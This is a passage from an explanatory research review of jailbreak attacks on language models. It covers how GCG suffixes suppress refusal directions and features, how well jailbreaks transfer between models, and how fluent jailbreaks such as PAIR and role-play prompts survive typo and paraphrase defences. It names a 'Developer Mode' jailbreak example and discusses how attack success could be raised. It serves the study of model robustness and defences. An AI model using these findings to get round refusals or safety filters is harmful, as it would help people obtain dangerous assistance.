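In the first of two further experiments that changed the amount of hijacking, Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for hijacking to GCG's search. The average suffix then worked on 21% of requests to Gemma 2, up from 11%. The figure rose from 2% to 9% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and from 35% to 39% on a small Qwen 2.5 model. This is better evidence than the correlation that hijacking helps suffixes work, although the added reward might have improved the search in other ways.

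In the second, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens, without changing the prompts.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Exam score before | Exam score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

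The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The success rates before the change are almost identical, presumably because of how the researchers chose the 1,500 test prompts, so they don't show that the models were equally vulnerable. Most of the jailbreaks depended on those few links, which the models hardly used for ordinary questions. A new search against the altered model might find suffixes that don't rely on them, since adaptive attacks have got around many other defences.

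### Does one direction suffice?

Some of the best evidence that refusal involves more than one direction comes from Arditi and colleagues themselves. They edited the models' weights so that no layer could write to the refusal direction, then tested them on 159 harmful requests with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Edited model | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without |
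|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Removing one direction was nearly as effective for Qwen as a separate GCG search for each request, but it was much less effective for Llama 2 with its system prompt, which spells out safety rules. Something must still have been preventing harmful answers in the Llama 2 models after the edit. Further tests suggested that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain the difference, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts.

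A model may represent harm and refusal separately. Arditi and colleagues point out that their result conflicts with *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others, which found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be true if the papers measured different things. A suffix might leave the representation of harm intact but keep it from triggering refusal.

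Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that harm features help to drive refusal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of features from a large dictionary, and researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Yeo and colleagues found some features that mattered for refusing every kind of harmful request, and others specific to one kind, such as violence. When they suppressed the specific features, which they took to represent harm, the general refusal features fell by about half. Suppressing random features had much less effect, even in sets 100 times as large.

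The next experiment used GPT-4o to turn each fluent jailbreak back into a plainly harmful request that the model refused. The table shows how much weaker the features were in the jailbreaks than in the plain requests.

| | Gemma: refusal features | Gemma: harm features | Llama: refusal features | Llama: harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Failed jailbreaks | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

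In Llama, successful jailbreaks weakened the refusal features four times as much as the harm features, as we would expect if the request still registered as harmful. In Gemma, both kinds of feature weakened sharply. These figures are correlational, but they suggest that even models of similar design can fail in different ways.

### Restoring refusal one feature at a time

An average over many jailbreaks can hide differences between them. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead look for the smallest internal change that makes a model refuse one particular jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It pairs up the tokens of the two prompts, then estimates the effect of copying each feature's value, at each token, from the plain prompt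 into the jailbreak. LOCA makes the change that it estimates will bring the model's prediction for the first token of its response closest to the prediction for the plain request, then recalculates and repeats.

On Llama 3.1 8B, about six to eight changes were enough on average, even in early layers. The averages were about 9 for Gemma 3 27B, 10 for Qwen 3 8B and 12 for Gemma 2 2B, though on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 the method worked reliably only in later layers. Each change affects one feature at one token, whereas Arditi and colleagues added their direction at every token. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even with 20 changes. Both averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose every change at the start, so their failure suggests that the position and order of the changes matter.

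In one case, the jailbreak told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to buy firearms illegally. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. The first strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmful requests, and the second weakened one that responds to requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a sign of harm and also made the request resemble harmless programming. In an earlier layer, restoring refusal took five changes, and the last of them strengthened a feature linked to harmless questions. They think they probably misread that feature, so their interpretation of the middle layer is also uncertain.

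LOCA also measures refusal imperfectly, because it checks only whether the first token matches the one that opens the original refusal. Some jailbreaks get the model to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. For about 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer started with the same word. LOCA still outperformed the two other methods in a check of full responses on 50 Llama jailbreaks.

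LOCA is an intervention, so it shows that the changes it makes can cause refusal. But a change that restores refusal need not reverse what the jailbreak did. For example, adding the refusal direction made a model refuse to discuss yoga, even though no jailbreak had suppressed anything there. Kumar and Ahuja also found that LOCA worked about as well when they paired the request tokens at random, which is another reason to doubt that it reverses the jailbreak's effect. They suspect that most tokens of a plain harmful request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may often be adding a general sign of harm.

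There could still be a single refusal direction. Many features in the early layers could feed into one direction in the middle layers, and a jailbreak could weaken that direction by interfering with any of them. Ablating the direction would then prevent refusal on nearly every request, as Arditi and colleagues found, even though different jailbreaks would interfere with different features.

### Comparing successes and failures by layer

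For each attack, Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations of successful and failed prompts at every layer. For most attacks the gap was widest in the final layers. For some, including PAIR and the random typos of Best-of-N, the gap changed sharply near the output, while for others it grew gradually from the middle layers onwards.

A gap in the final layers is almost inevitable, because those layers determine the next token and a model about to refuse has to differ there from one about to answer. The gradual cases are more informative, because a difference in the middle layers can't be explained so easily by the choice of the first word. However, Xu and colleagues didn't change the activations, and plain GCG was not among their 13 attacks.

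They also found that in a deep layer, jailbreak prompts formed a separate region far from harmless prompts. This is compatible with the Qwen experiment, where the suffix made harmful requests resemble harmless ones, because that resemblance was along a single direction. A jailbreak and a harmless request can have the same projection and still be far apart, like (2, −1) and (−1, 3) in the earlier example.

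Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) used suffixes to probe refusal in models of various sizes, and the larger models resisted the attacks that were possible with the limited computing power available.

### Between a working suffix and a random one

No published study appears to have gradually damaged a working suffix while recording the model's activations. The link between an edit and the return of the refusal signal is therefore an inference.

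In the Qwen experiment, the signal along the refusal direction was weak with the suffix intact and strong with a random suffix of the same length. A random suffix is roughly what remains after someone has replaced every token, so the signal must recover at some point as tokens are replaced. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens after one replacement or ten, or whether the signal recovers before the model starts to refuse.

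In the closest existing experiment, Yeo and colleagues added suffixes one token at a time and measured the refusal features after each token. They used fluent suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire, because GCG didn't work well on either of their models. In an example from Gemma, the features dropped sharply at the word "fictional". After that, suppressing the harm features had much less additional effect, which suggests that the word was already interfering with the same process. The complete suffixes weakened the refusal features by an average of 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama.

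If GCG suffixes behave like that example, a few critical tokens account for most of a suffix's effect, much as Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggested for characters. Alternatively, each token might add a little to the suffix's influence on the template tokens. Each edit would then restore part of the refusal signal, and the model would start to refuse once the signal passed some threshold. Both accounts fit the smooth average decline that Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured.

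Researchers could distinguish them by replacing the tokens of many working suffixes one at a time, in different orders. After each replacement, they would record the projection onto the refusal direction, the suffix's dominance and the response. Replacing a critical token would make the projection jump suddenly, regardless of when it was replaced. Ben-Tov and colleagues have released their code and data, so this wouldn't require a new search for suffixes.

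## Do jailbreaks found on one model work on another?

Some do, but whether a jailbreak transfers depends heavily on the second model. GCG suffixes have often worked on other models with light refusal training, but seldom on those with heavy refusal training. A suffix made for one request also frequently works for other requests to the same model.

Transfer tests whether working suffixes sit in isolated regions. A suffix that exploits something many models learn, such as a common way of representing harmful requests, should work on several of them, whereas one that exploits accidents of one model's weights should not work on a model with different weights. But a suffix may also transfer because two models trained on the same text share the same accidents, or because the second model refuses so weakly that it complies when given almost any odd string.

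### The original claim

Zou and colleagues looked for suffixes that would transfer by searching on several models and requests at once. They ran GCG twice on 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna, then a third time with two sizes of Guanaco added. Both chatbots are built from Llama models. When they added the resulting suffixes to 388 other requests, several open models that they hadn't used in the search answered nearly all of them. The table shows the success rates on commercial models from 2023.

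| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix is the other three joined together. The last row uses the most lenient measure, in which a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes works. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9% and 53.6%.) PaLM 2 also had eight tries at each prompt.

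The four suffixes tended to work on the same requests, presumably those that GPT-4 refused least firmly. On GPT-4, the joined suffix worked for 24.2% of requests. If that suffix and the two others in the table had succeeded independently, at least one of the three would have worked for 65% of requests, but at least one of the four worked for only 47%.

Zou and colleagues also tracked transfer during the search on four models. Success on other models rose in the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. They read this as overfitting. If so, GCG first finds weaknesses that many models share, then loses some of them as it fits the suffix to details of Vicuna and Guanaco. This comes from a single run, but it suggests that one suffix can exploit both shared and model-specific weaknesses.

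The GPT-3.5 column calls for caution because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, so it is partly a copy of the model on which its suffixes worked best. The same paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023), raises this point and proposes testing it by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes made on those copies work better on the originals than Vicuna's did.

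### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the search with the same kinds of source model: the smaller Vicuna alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They made three suffixes for each group and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much more often requests succeeded with a suffix than without one, and averaged the increase over the three suffixes. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made success easier.

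Some suffixes worked on Guanaco and MPT, neither of which had safety training by preference optimisation. The average rise was zero on three models that did have it: Gemma 7B, the smaller Llama 2 chat model and one version of Starling.

They judged responses with Llama Guard, which missed 61% of real jailbreaks in the comparison by Chao and colleagues, and gave it only the first 64 tokens of each response. It could therefore have missed some successes, but probably not many. If the suffixes had worked on 10% of requests, trying three suffixes on 25 requests each would have produced seven or eight successes, and a judge with that error rate would have caught about three.

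Meade and colleagues then made suffixes on the preference-optimised models themselves, using six models individually and three pairs. Again they found no consistent transfer, even between the two sizes of Llama 2 chat, which come from the same developer and were trained in much the same way.

This is weaker evidence for regions peculiar to each model than it appears, because many of these suffixes barely worked on the model they were made on. On the larger Llama 2 chat model, its own suffixes raised the success rate by an average of four percentage points. Of the three suffixes made on both Llama 2 models together, two got no harmful answers from either. We can learn very little about transfer from a suffix that doesn't work on its original model. The experiment mainly shows that it was hard to find working suffixes for these models with GCG in 24 hours.

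Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones, and they reproduced some of them, including the transfer to GPT-3.5 (though they saw little to GPT-4). They object to the word "universal". They accept that transferable suffixes may exist for preference-optimised models, but deny that GCG finds them in most runs or that a suffix from one group of models works on most others. The two papers also report different measures. Zou and colleagues reported the best suffix or any success among several, while Meade and colleagues reported the average. If three suffixes raise success by 0, 0 and 60 points, the best gain is 60 points and the average is 20.

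Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that stronger searches later succeeded on Llama 2 and Gemma 7B, so the earlier failed searches did not prove that these models were robust. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix found by GCG on one model, for one request, can already be universal and transferable. This is hard to reconcile with the averages above unless only a minority of runs happen to produce such suffixes.

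### Copying refusals without copying robustness

The contrast between preference-optimised models and those that were only fine-tuned could come from many differences between them, such as their size, their original training data or how often they refuse. Meade and colleagues removed several of these differences for one of their models by fine-tuning the Llama 2 base model on ordinary conversations in which Llama 2 chat had written the responses. The resulting copy shares a base model with Llama 2 chat and behaves almost identically on plain harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of them, and Llama 2 chat gave none.

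GCG reached high success rates against the copy within its first few steps, while Llama 2 chat was much slower and harder to break. The copy had learned to refuse without learning whatever made Llama 2 chat's refusals hard to remove. But the copy may have been trained on far less safety data, so this doesn't prove that preference optimisation made the difference.

Meade and colleagues found the same divide when they tried suffixes from 21 groups of source models and kept the best group for each target. Even the best group's suffixes had almost no effect on Llama 2 chat or Starling, but suffixes transferred well to two fine-tuned models, Koala and Saferpaca. Koala is an easy target, since it answered 20% of harmful requests without a suffix. Saferpaca answered only 2%, so weak refusal of plain requests can't explain the transfer to it.

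Fine-tuned models were also vulnerable to suffixes made for other requests. On four of them, suffixes worked better on 25 new requests from AdvBench than on the 25 used in the search, probably because the new ones happened to be easier. The suffixes also worked on hate speech and on controversial topics such as vaccination, which the search had not covered. They worked less well on a set of harmful questions from Anthropic's training data.

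### Three measurements that predict transfer

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that would predict which suffixes work on which requests. For each of the four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, or 10,000 in total. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A person checked 2,000 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them.

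All three of their predictors use the refusal direction. The first, refusal connectivity, is how far the plain request lies along that direction. The second, suffix push, is how far the suffix moves the request back along it. The third, orthogonal shift, is how far the suffix moves the request at right angles to it. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation of the plain request, $\mathbf{a}'$ the activation with the suffix, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1, then

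$$\text{connectivity}=\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{a},\qquad \text{push}=\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{a}'$$

$$\text{orthogonal shift}=\big\lVert(\mathbf{a}'-\mathbf{a})+\text{push}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}\big\rVert$$

The last formula takes the whole movement, cancels the part along the refusal direction and measures what is left. (The paper doesn't scale the direction to length 1, which makes no difference to the results because it standardises every predictor.)

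Take the invented two-number activations from earlier, with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and a harmful request at (1, 7). Here are two suffixes with the same push:

| Invented prompt | Activation | Position along refusal direction | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | (1, 7) | 5 | | |
| With suffix A | (2, −1) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| With suffix B | (−2.2, 4.6) | 1 | 4 | 0 |

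For suffix A, the whole movement is (1, −8). Adding back the push, $4\times(0.8,\,0.6)=(3.2,\,2.4)$, leaves (4.2, −5.6), which has length 7. Suffix B only weakens the refusal signal, while suffix A weakens it by the same amount and also changes much else about how the model represents the prompt.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability of success. They gave each request and each suffix its own baseline so that a few very easy requests or very strong suffixes wouldn't dominate the result. Each weight is the change in the log-odds of success when its predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others are average.

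| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

All of these are statistically significant except the −0.18. Suffix push has the largest positive weight on every model. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, the fitted chance of success is about 3%, and one extra standard deviation of push raises it to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises it from 0.14% to 0.41%, so even suffixes with a strong push rarely work there.

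The evidence on orthogonal shift is mixed, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it as a predictor. In the first version of the paper, which had only 100 suffixes each for Vicuna and Llama 2, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models. With more suffixes and separate baselines, a larger shift was associated with less success on Vicuna and Llama 2.

With suffix push, as in the suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues, a weaker refusal signal could be a result of success rather than its cause. Refusal connectivity avoids this problem because it comes from the plain request, before anyone adds a suffix. But the 990,000 combinations seem to include requests that a model answers without any suffix. This may explain much of the very large weight on Vicuna, which fails to refuse some of them.

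Two experiments tested whether changing these quantities changes success. When the researchers reworded requests, those that moved further along the refusal direction tended to become harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). When they changed GCG's search on Llama 3.2 to also reward push, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six reward strengths. The two strongest rewards produced suffixes that did worse than ordinary ones. Push therefore seems to have some causal effect on transfer, but much less than the regression weights suggest.

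Similarity in meaning between two requests had little effect on whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. In a regression with all the predictors, similarity's weight ranged from −0.05 on Vicuna to 0.62 on Llama 2, where push had a weight of 3.62. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Both results would be hard to explain if each request had its own set of working suffixes. They fit better with a weakness in the model itself, which some suffixes exploit more strongly than others.

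### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

The refusal direction can help explain transfer between requests on one model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) proposed a broader explanation for transfer between models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*: two models that represent ordinary text similarly tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreak prompts.

One study tested jailbreaks on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent each of the 10,329 resulting prompts to every model ten times. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much specific, harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on a model was its average score over the ten responses, and it counted as a success on another model if at least one response there scored 0.5 or higher.

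For nearly one prompt in five, the scores for the same model's ten responses included both the lowest and highest possible. A researcher who collected only one response per prompt could easily mistake bad luck for a failure to transfer.

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary instructions and no harmful ones, so that the models' refusals wouldn't affect the result. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, and did the same in the other model. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

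$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

Suppose we compare the three nearest neighbours of "bake bread" in two models. They are "make pizza", "boil rice" and "brew beer" in one model, and "make pizza", "boil rice" and "grow wheat" in the other. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the similarity is 0.5. This method compares only which instructions are close together, so it works even if the models' activations differ in size.

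They then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the second. Pure guessing would score 50%. Pairs of very similar models always had high scores. Scores for less similar pairs varied, and some were also high. Similarity and score were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

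So similarity may be enough for transfer without being necessary. But AUROC measures whether two models rank prompts in the same order, not how many jailbreaks transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts work on the second model, and those 50 were also the strongest on the first, the score is perfect even though every other prompt that worked on the first model fails on the second. This could explain how the result fits with the failures between the two Llama 2 models. The mix of strategies could also explain it, since most of the 33 use fluent text, encodings or formatting rules, and only a few are GCG suffixes.

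A correlation across existing models also can't isolate the effect of similarity, because models in one family share data, developers and refusal training. Angell and colleagues therefore made three pairs of models more alike. For each pair, they took a student model from one family and trained it on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful instructions so that it would keep refusing. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

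Similarity rose in all three teacher-student pairs. The largest rise, from 0.28 to 0.42, was with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, and the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. After the training, prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than they had before, and so did new GCG suffixes made on the student.

This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, though on open models. It is the best evidence here that shared structure helps jailbreaks transfer. It also shows that the ChatGPT data used to train Vicuna could have raised transfer to GPT-3.5 even if that data contained no harmful answers.

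It is less certain that internal similarity is the cause. The student also learned to phrase its answers like the teacher, so GCG's suffixes might transfer better just because both models now begin their answers in the same way. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while the transfer curves did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at a single layer. A useful control would be to train the student on a third model's answers, which should raise transfer to the original teacher much less.

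### Weak targets and common ancestors

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two. Suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 so rarely that the researchers found nothing significant in their regression for that direction.

It may seem that the two models can't share a weakness if transfer mostly goes one way. But different amounts of vulnerability would produce the same pattern. Let $A$ be the set of suffixes that work on Llama 3.2 and $B$ the set that work on Qwen. If we picked suffixes at random from each set, then

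$$\frac{\text{transfer from Llama to Qwen}}{\text{transfer from Qwen to Llama}}=\frac{|A\cap B|/|A|}{|A\cap B|/|B|}=\frac{|B|}{|A|}$$

Suppose 1,000 suffixes work on Llama, 100,000 work on Qwen and 500 work on both. Half of Llama's suffixes then work on Qwen, but only 0.5% of Qwen's work on Llama, even though the overlap is the same 500 suffixes. Lopsided transfer can therefore depend more on how easy each model is to jailbreak than on what the models share, though this calculation is only a guide because GCG doesn't pick suffixes at random.

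For the same reason, a high transfer rate means little without a baseline. If half of all strings would make Qwen comply, a 50% transfer rate from Llama would not be evidence that the two models share anything. This seems to be what happened with Vicuna in the experiments by Eddoubi and colleagues, where strings from four different models succeeded at nearly equal rates.

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) made jailbreaks for three large models and tried them on six small ones, hoping the small models could serve as an early warning. Transfer was very uneven and was strongest to some of the smallest models, such as OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. Sampling more responses from each small model added little.

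OPT-125M has had no refusal training, so the jailbreak had no refusal to overcome. In one example that Cai and colleagues present as successful transfer, the prompt asked about a bot that spreads hate speech, and OPT-125M rambled about how often the bot would try to kill it. Harmless prompts almost never led to unsafe responses from the small models, so using such responses as an early warning would produce few false alarms. But testing for transfer would require comparing responses to the jailbreaks with responses to the same harmful requests sent without a jailbreak.

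Testing models that share an ancestor can also inflate measured transfer rates. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that developers had fine-tuned from the same open model. For descendants of the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the original model's activations predicted with about 75% accuracy or more whether a jailbreak would work on a new descendant. Fine-tuning evidently leaves many of the original weaknesses in place, so success on ten such descendants would be closer to one independent observation than to ten.

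Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that jailbreaks will transfer, however. Meade and colleagues made a copy of Llama 2 chat from the same base model, and it was far easier to break than the original. Refusal training can remove much of the vulnerability that two related models would otherwise share.

### Isolated or shared?

In the models that Ball and colleagues and Meade and colleagues studied, many suffixes found for one request also work on unrelated requests. This rules out, at least for those models, the idea that each request has its own separate pocket of working suffixes.

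The evidence suggests that models share weaknesses, which individual suffixes exploit to very different degrees. The distillation experiment is hard to explain if the regions where jailbreaks work are accidents of each model's weights, because training a student on harmless text from a teacher shouldn't move the student's regions towards the teacher's. But transfer falls late in GCG's search and is rare to heavily trained models, which suggests that many suffixes also depend on details of the model they came from. Shared weaknesses may be enough for a suffix to work on a model that refuses weakly, but on one that refuses firmly it may also need those details, which don't carry over.

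If that's right, the suffixes that transfer best should also survive the most edits. A suffix that pushes a prompt far past the boundary between refusal and compliance should still work after losing some of its effect, whether the loss comes from a typo or a change of model. Ball and colleagues have already measured transfer for 40,000 suffixes, so damaging a sample of those would test this with little extra work.

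## Do natural-language jailbreaks survive changes that break suffixes?

A large share of natural-language jailbreaks still work after typos that break most GCG suffixes, and some also survive a complete rewording. Paraphrasing is less predictable than adding typos, since it has broken some jailbreaks and revived others that a developer had blocked. Rewording alone can even get a plain request answered.

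### Typos in fluent prompts

If the reader in the library example claims to be "prooKreading a stu%y guide", the claim is still easy to understand despite the typos, whereas the suffix "lantern)} quorum ~~ Tuesday seven" has no meaning to preserve.

The fairest comparison is between PAIR's fluent jailbreaks and GCG suffixes, because Robey and colleagues tested both against SmoothLLM, which takes a vote among a model's responses to damaged copies of a prompt. SmoothLLM cut GCG's attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna about a hundredfold. It only halved PAIR's ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

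The vote exaggerates these differences. With ten copies, the attack gets through only if at least six of them work. If each damaged copy works 55% of the time, the attack gets through half the time, as PAIR did on Vicuna. If each works 28% of the time, the attack gets through 3.4% of the time, a 29-fold cut. Halving each copy's success rate therefore makes the attack about 15 times less likely to get through. At 22%, the attack gets through only 1% of the time, so a single damaged prompt can still work about one time in five even when the vote cuts the attack's success a hundredfold. Prompts also differ in how fragile they are, so PAIR's ASR on Vicuna could have halved because half of the prompts withstood the damage and the rest broke easily.

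Kumarappan and Mehrotra found a slower decline and a higher floor for PAIR, and neither result depends on a vote. They argue that a suffix depends on its exact characters, while a PAIR prompt works through its meaning.

Even this comparison isn't quite fair. Six typos are a smaller share of a long prompt than of a short one. In a PAIR prompt, the harmful request is also part of the attack text, so researchers can't damage only the attack, as they can with a suffix. When a damaged PAIR prompt fails, the typos may have spoiled the persuasion or made the request hard to read.

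### Is PAIR a semantic attack?

Researchers disagree about how to classify PAIR. Kumarappan and Mehrotra, like Robey and colleagues, call it a semantic attack, one that works through the prompt's meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) groups it with GCG as a token-level attack, on the grounds that automated attacks leave unusual text in a compact part of the prompt.

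One way to measure unusual text is perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where a reference model supplies the probabilities. Ordinary prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it. Nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000, according to a measurement that Pratap and colleagues cite.

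PAIR prompts are harder than GCG strings to detect by their perplexity. In tests by Robey and colleagues, a filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts stopped nearly all GCG attacks but reduced PAIR's ASR by only 32% across four models. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's ASR by 60%.

The disagreement comes from sorting attacks in two ways, by how the prompt is found and by whether its text is fluent. Like GCG, PAIR uses a program to search for prompts, but the prompts it finds are fluent. Pratap and colleagues report that token-level attacks have high perplexity and fail after 10% of characters change, but both measurements come from GCG. Which edits break a prompt depends more on its text than on who or what wrote it, so PAIR belongs with the natural-language jailbreaks for this question.

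### Testing public jailbreaks on newer models

Pratap and colleagues tested whether defences designed for suffixes also stop fluent jailbreaks. They gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and academic papers, and some they had written themselves. One asks the model to play a group of plane crash survivors with useful professions. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, ranging from Phi-4, released in late 2024, to recent versions of Gemma and Qwen. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what they would expect if each defence relied on an assumption that fluent jailbreaks violate.

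The audit has 13,800 records, but 6,000 of them come from multi-turn conversations, and 3,000 come from testing a perplexity filter at five thresholds. The success rates without a defence are based on 100 responses per model.

Three of the defences edit copies of the prompt and take a vote across the model's responses. SmoothLLM swaps 10% of the characters in each of ten copies. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies and has the model fill in the gaps. Semantic Smoothing makes seven rewrites that should keep the meaning, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or changing the verb tense. The perplexity filter leaves the prompt unchanged, so it serves as a rough control.

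| Model | No defence | Characters swapped | Gaps refilled | Rewritten | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the models refused all 100 prompts even with no defence applied, so they can't be used to test whether working jailbreaks survive edits. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from Granite and Phi-4.

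On those two models, fluent jailbreaks survived typos and rewriting. The success rate on Granite fell by seven points when SmoothLLM swapped a tenth of the characters, a drop that could easily be chance. When the prompts were rewritten, the rate rose by 6.5 points on Granite and 8 on Phi-4, but neither rise would be statistically significant by the test Pratap and colleagues used for their other comparisons.

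They give more weight to Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under character swaps. They think typos disturb the surface patterns that refusal training relied on but leave the story readable, and that this is enough to make a model answer if it was already close to doing so. This would fit the Best-of-N results, in which random typos got many more answers than repeating a request unchanged.

But the evidence for that explanation is weak. The difference has a p-value of about 0.03 and comes from one of 30 combinations of model and defence, with no adjustment for multiple comparisons. The vote could also explain some of the difference. A prompt that works on 75% of single tries passes a vote among ten responses about 92% of the time, even with no edits. In the most favourable case, voting alone would have raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to about 30%. Taking the same vote among ten responses to the unedited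 prompt would separate the effect of the typos from that of the vote.

The perplexity filter gives another reason for caution. It never flagged a prompt for high perplexity, yet Gemma's success rate was 5% in those runs after 0% without a defence. A filter can't make a model answer more often, so the model's random choices or the judge must have varied between runs. We shouldn't read much into differences of a few points in this table. (The fall on Phi-4 may be real, because a second rule in the filter, based on token ratios, caught about a quarter of the records.)

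The largest change in the table was on Granite, where the jailbreak success rate halved, from 56% to 28%, when the model had to fill in hidden tokens. This drop is far too large to put down to chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the gaps sometimes removed enough of the role-play to spoil it. On Phi-4, the success rate rose by 12 points under the same treatment, though the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. They expected the model to rebuild each jailbreak from the text around the gaps, as instructed, and Phi-4 may have done so.

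Pratap and colleagues also tested Erase-and-Check, which deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The attacks succeeded in 79 of 600 conversations (13.16%) whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. Erase-and-Check uses the shortened prompts only to decide whether to block the original, so the constant rate shows that the filter's decisions didn't depend on how much was deleted. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the attacks don't depend on any single stretch of text. That may be true, but testing whether half a jailbreak still works would require sending that half to the model.

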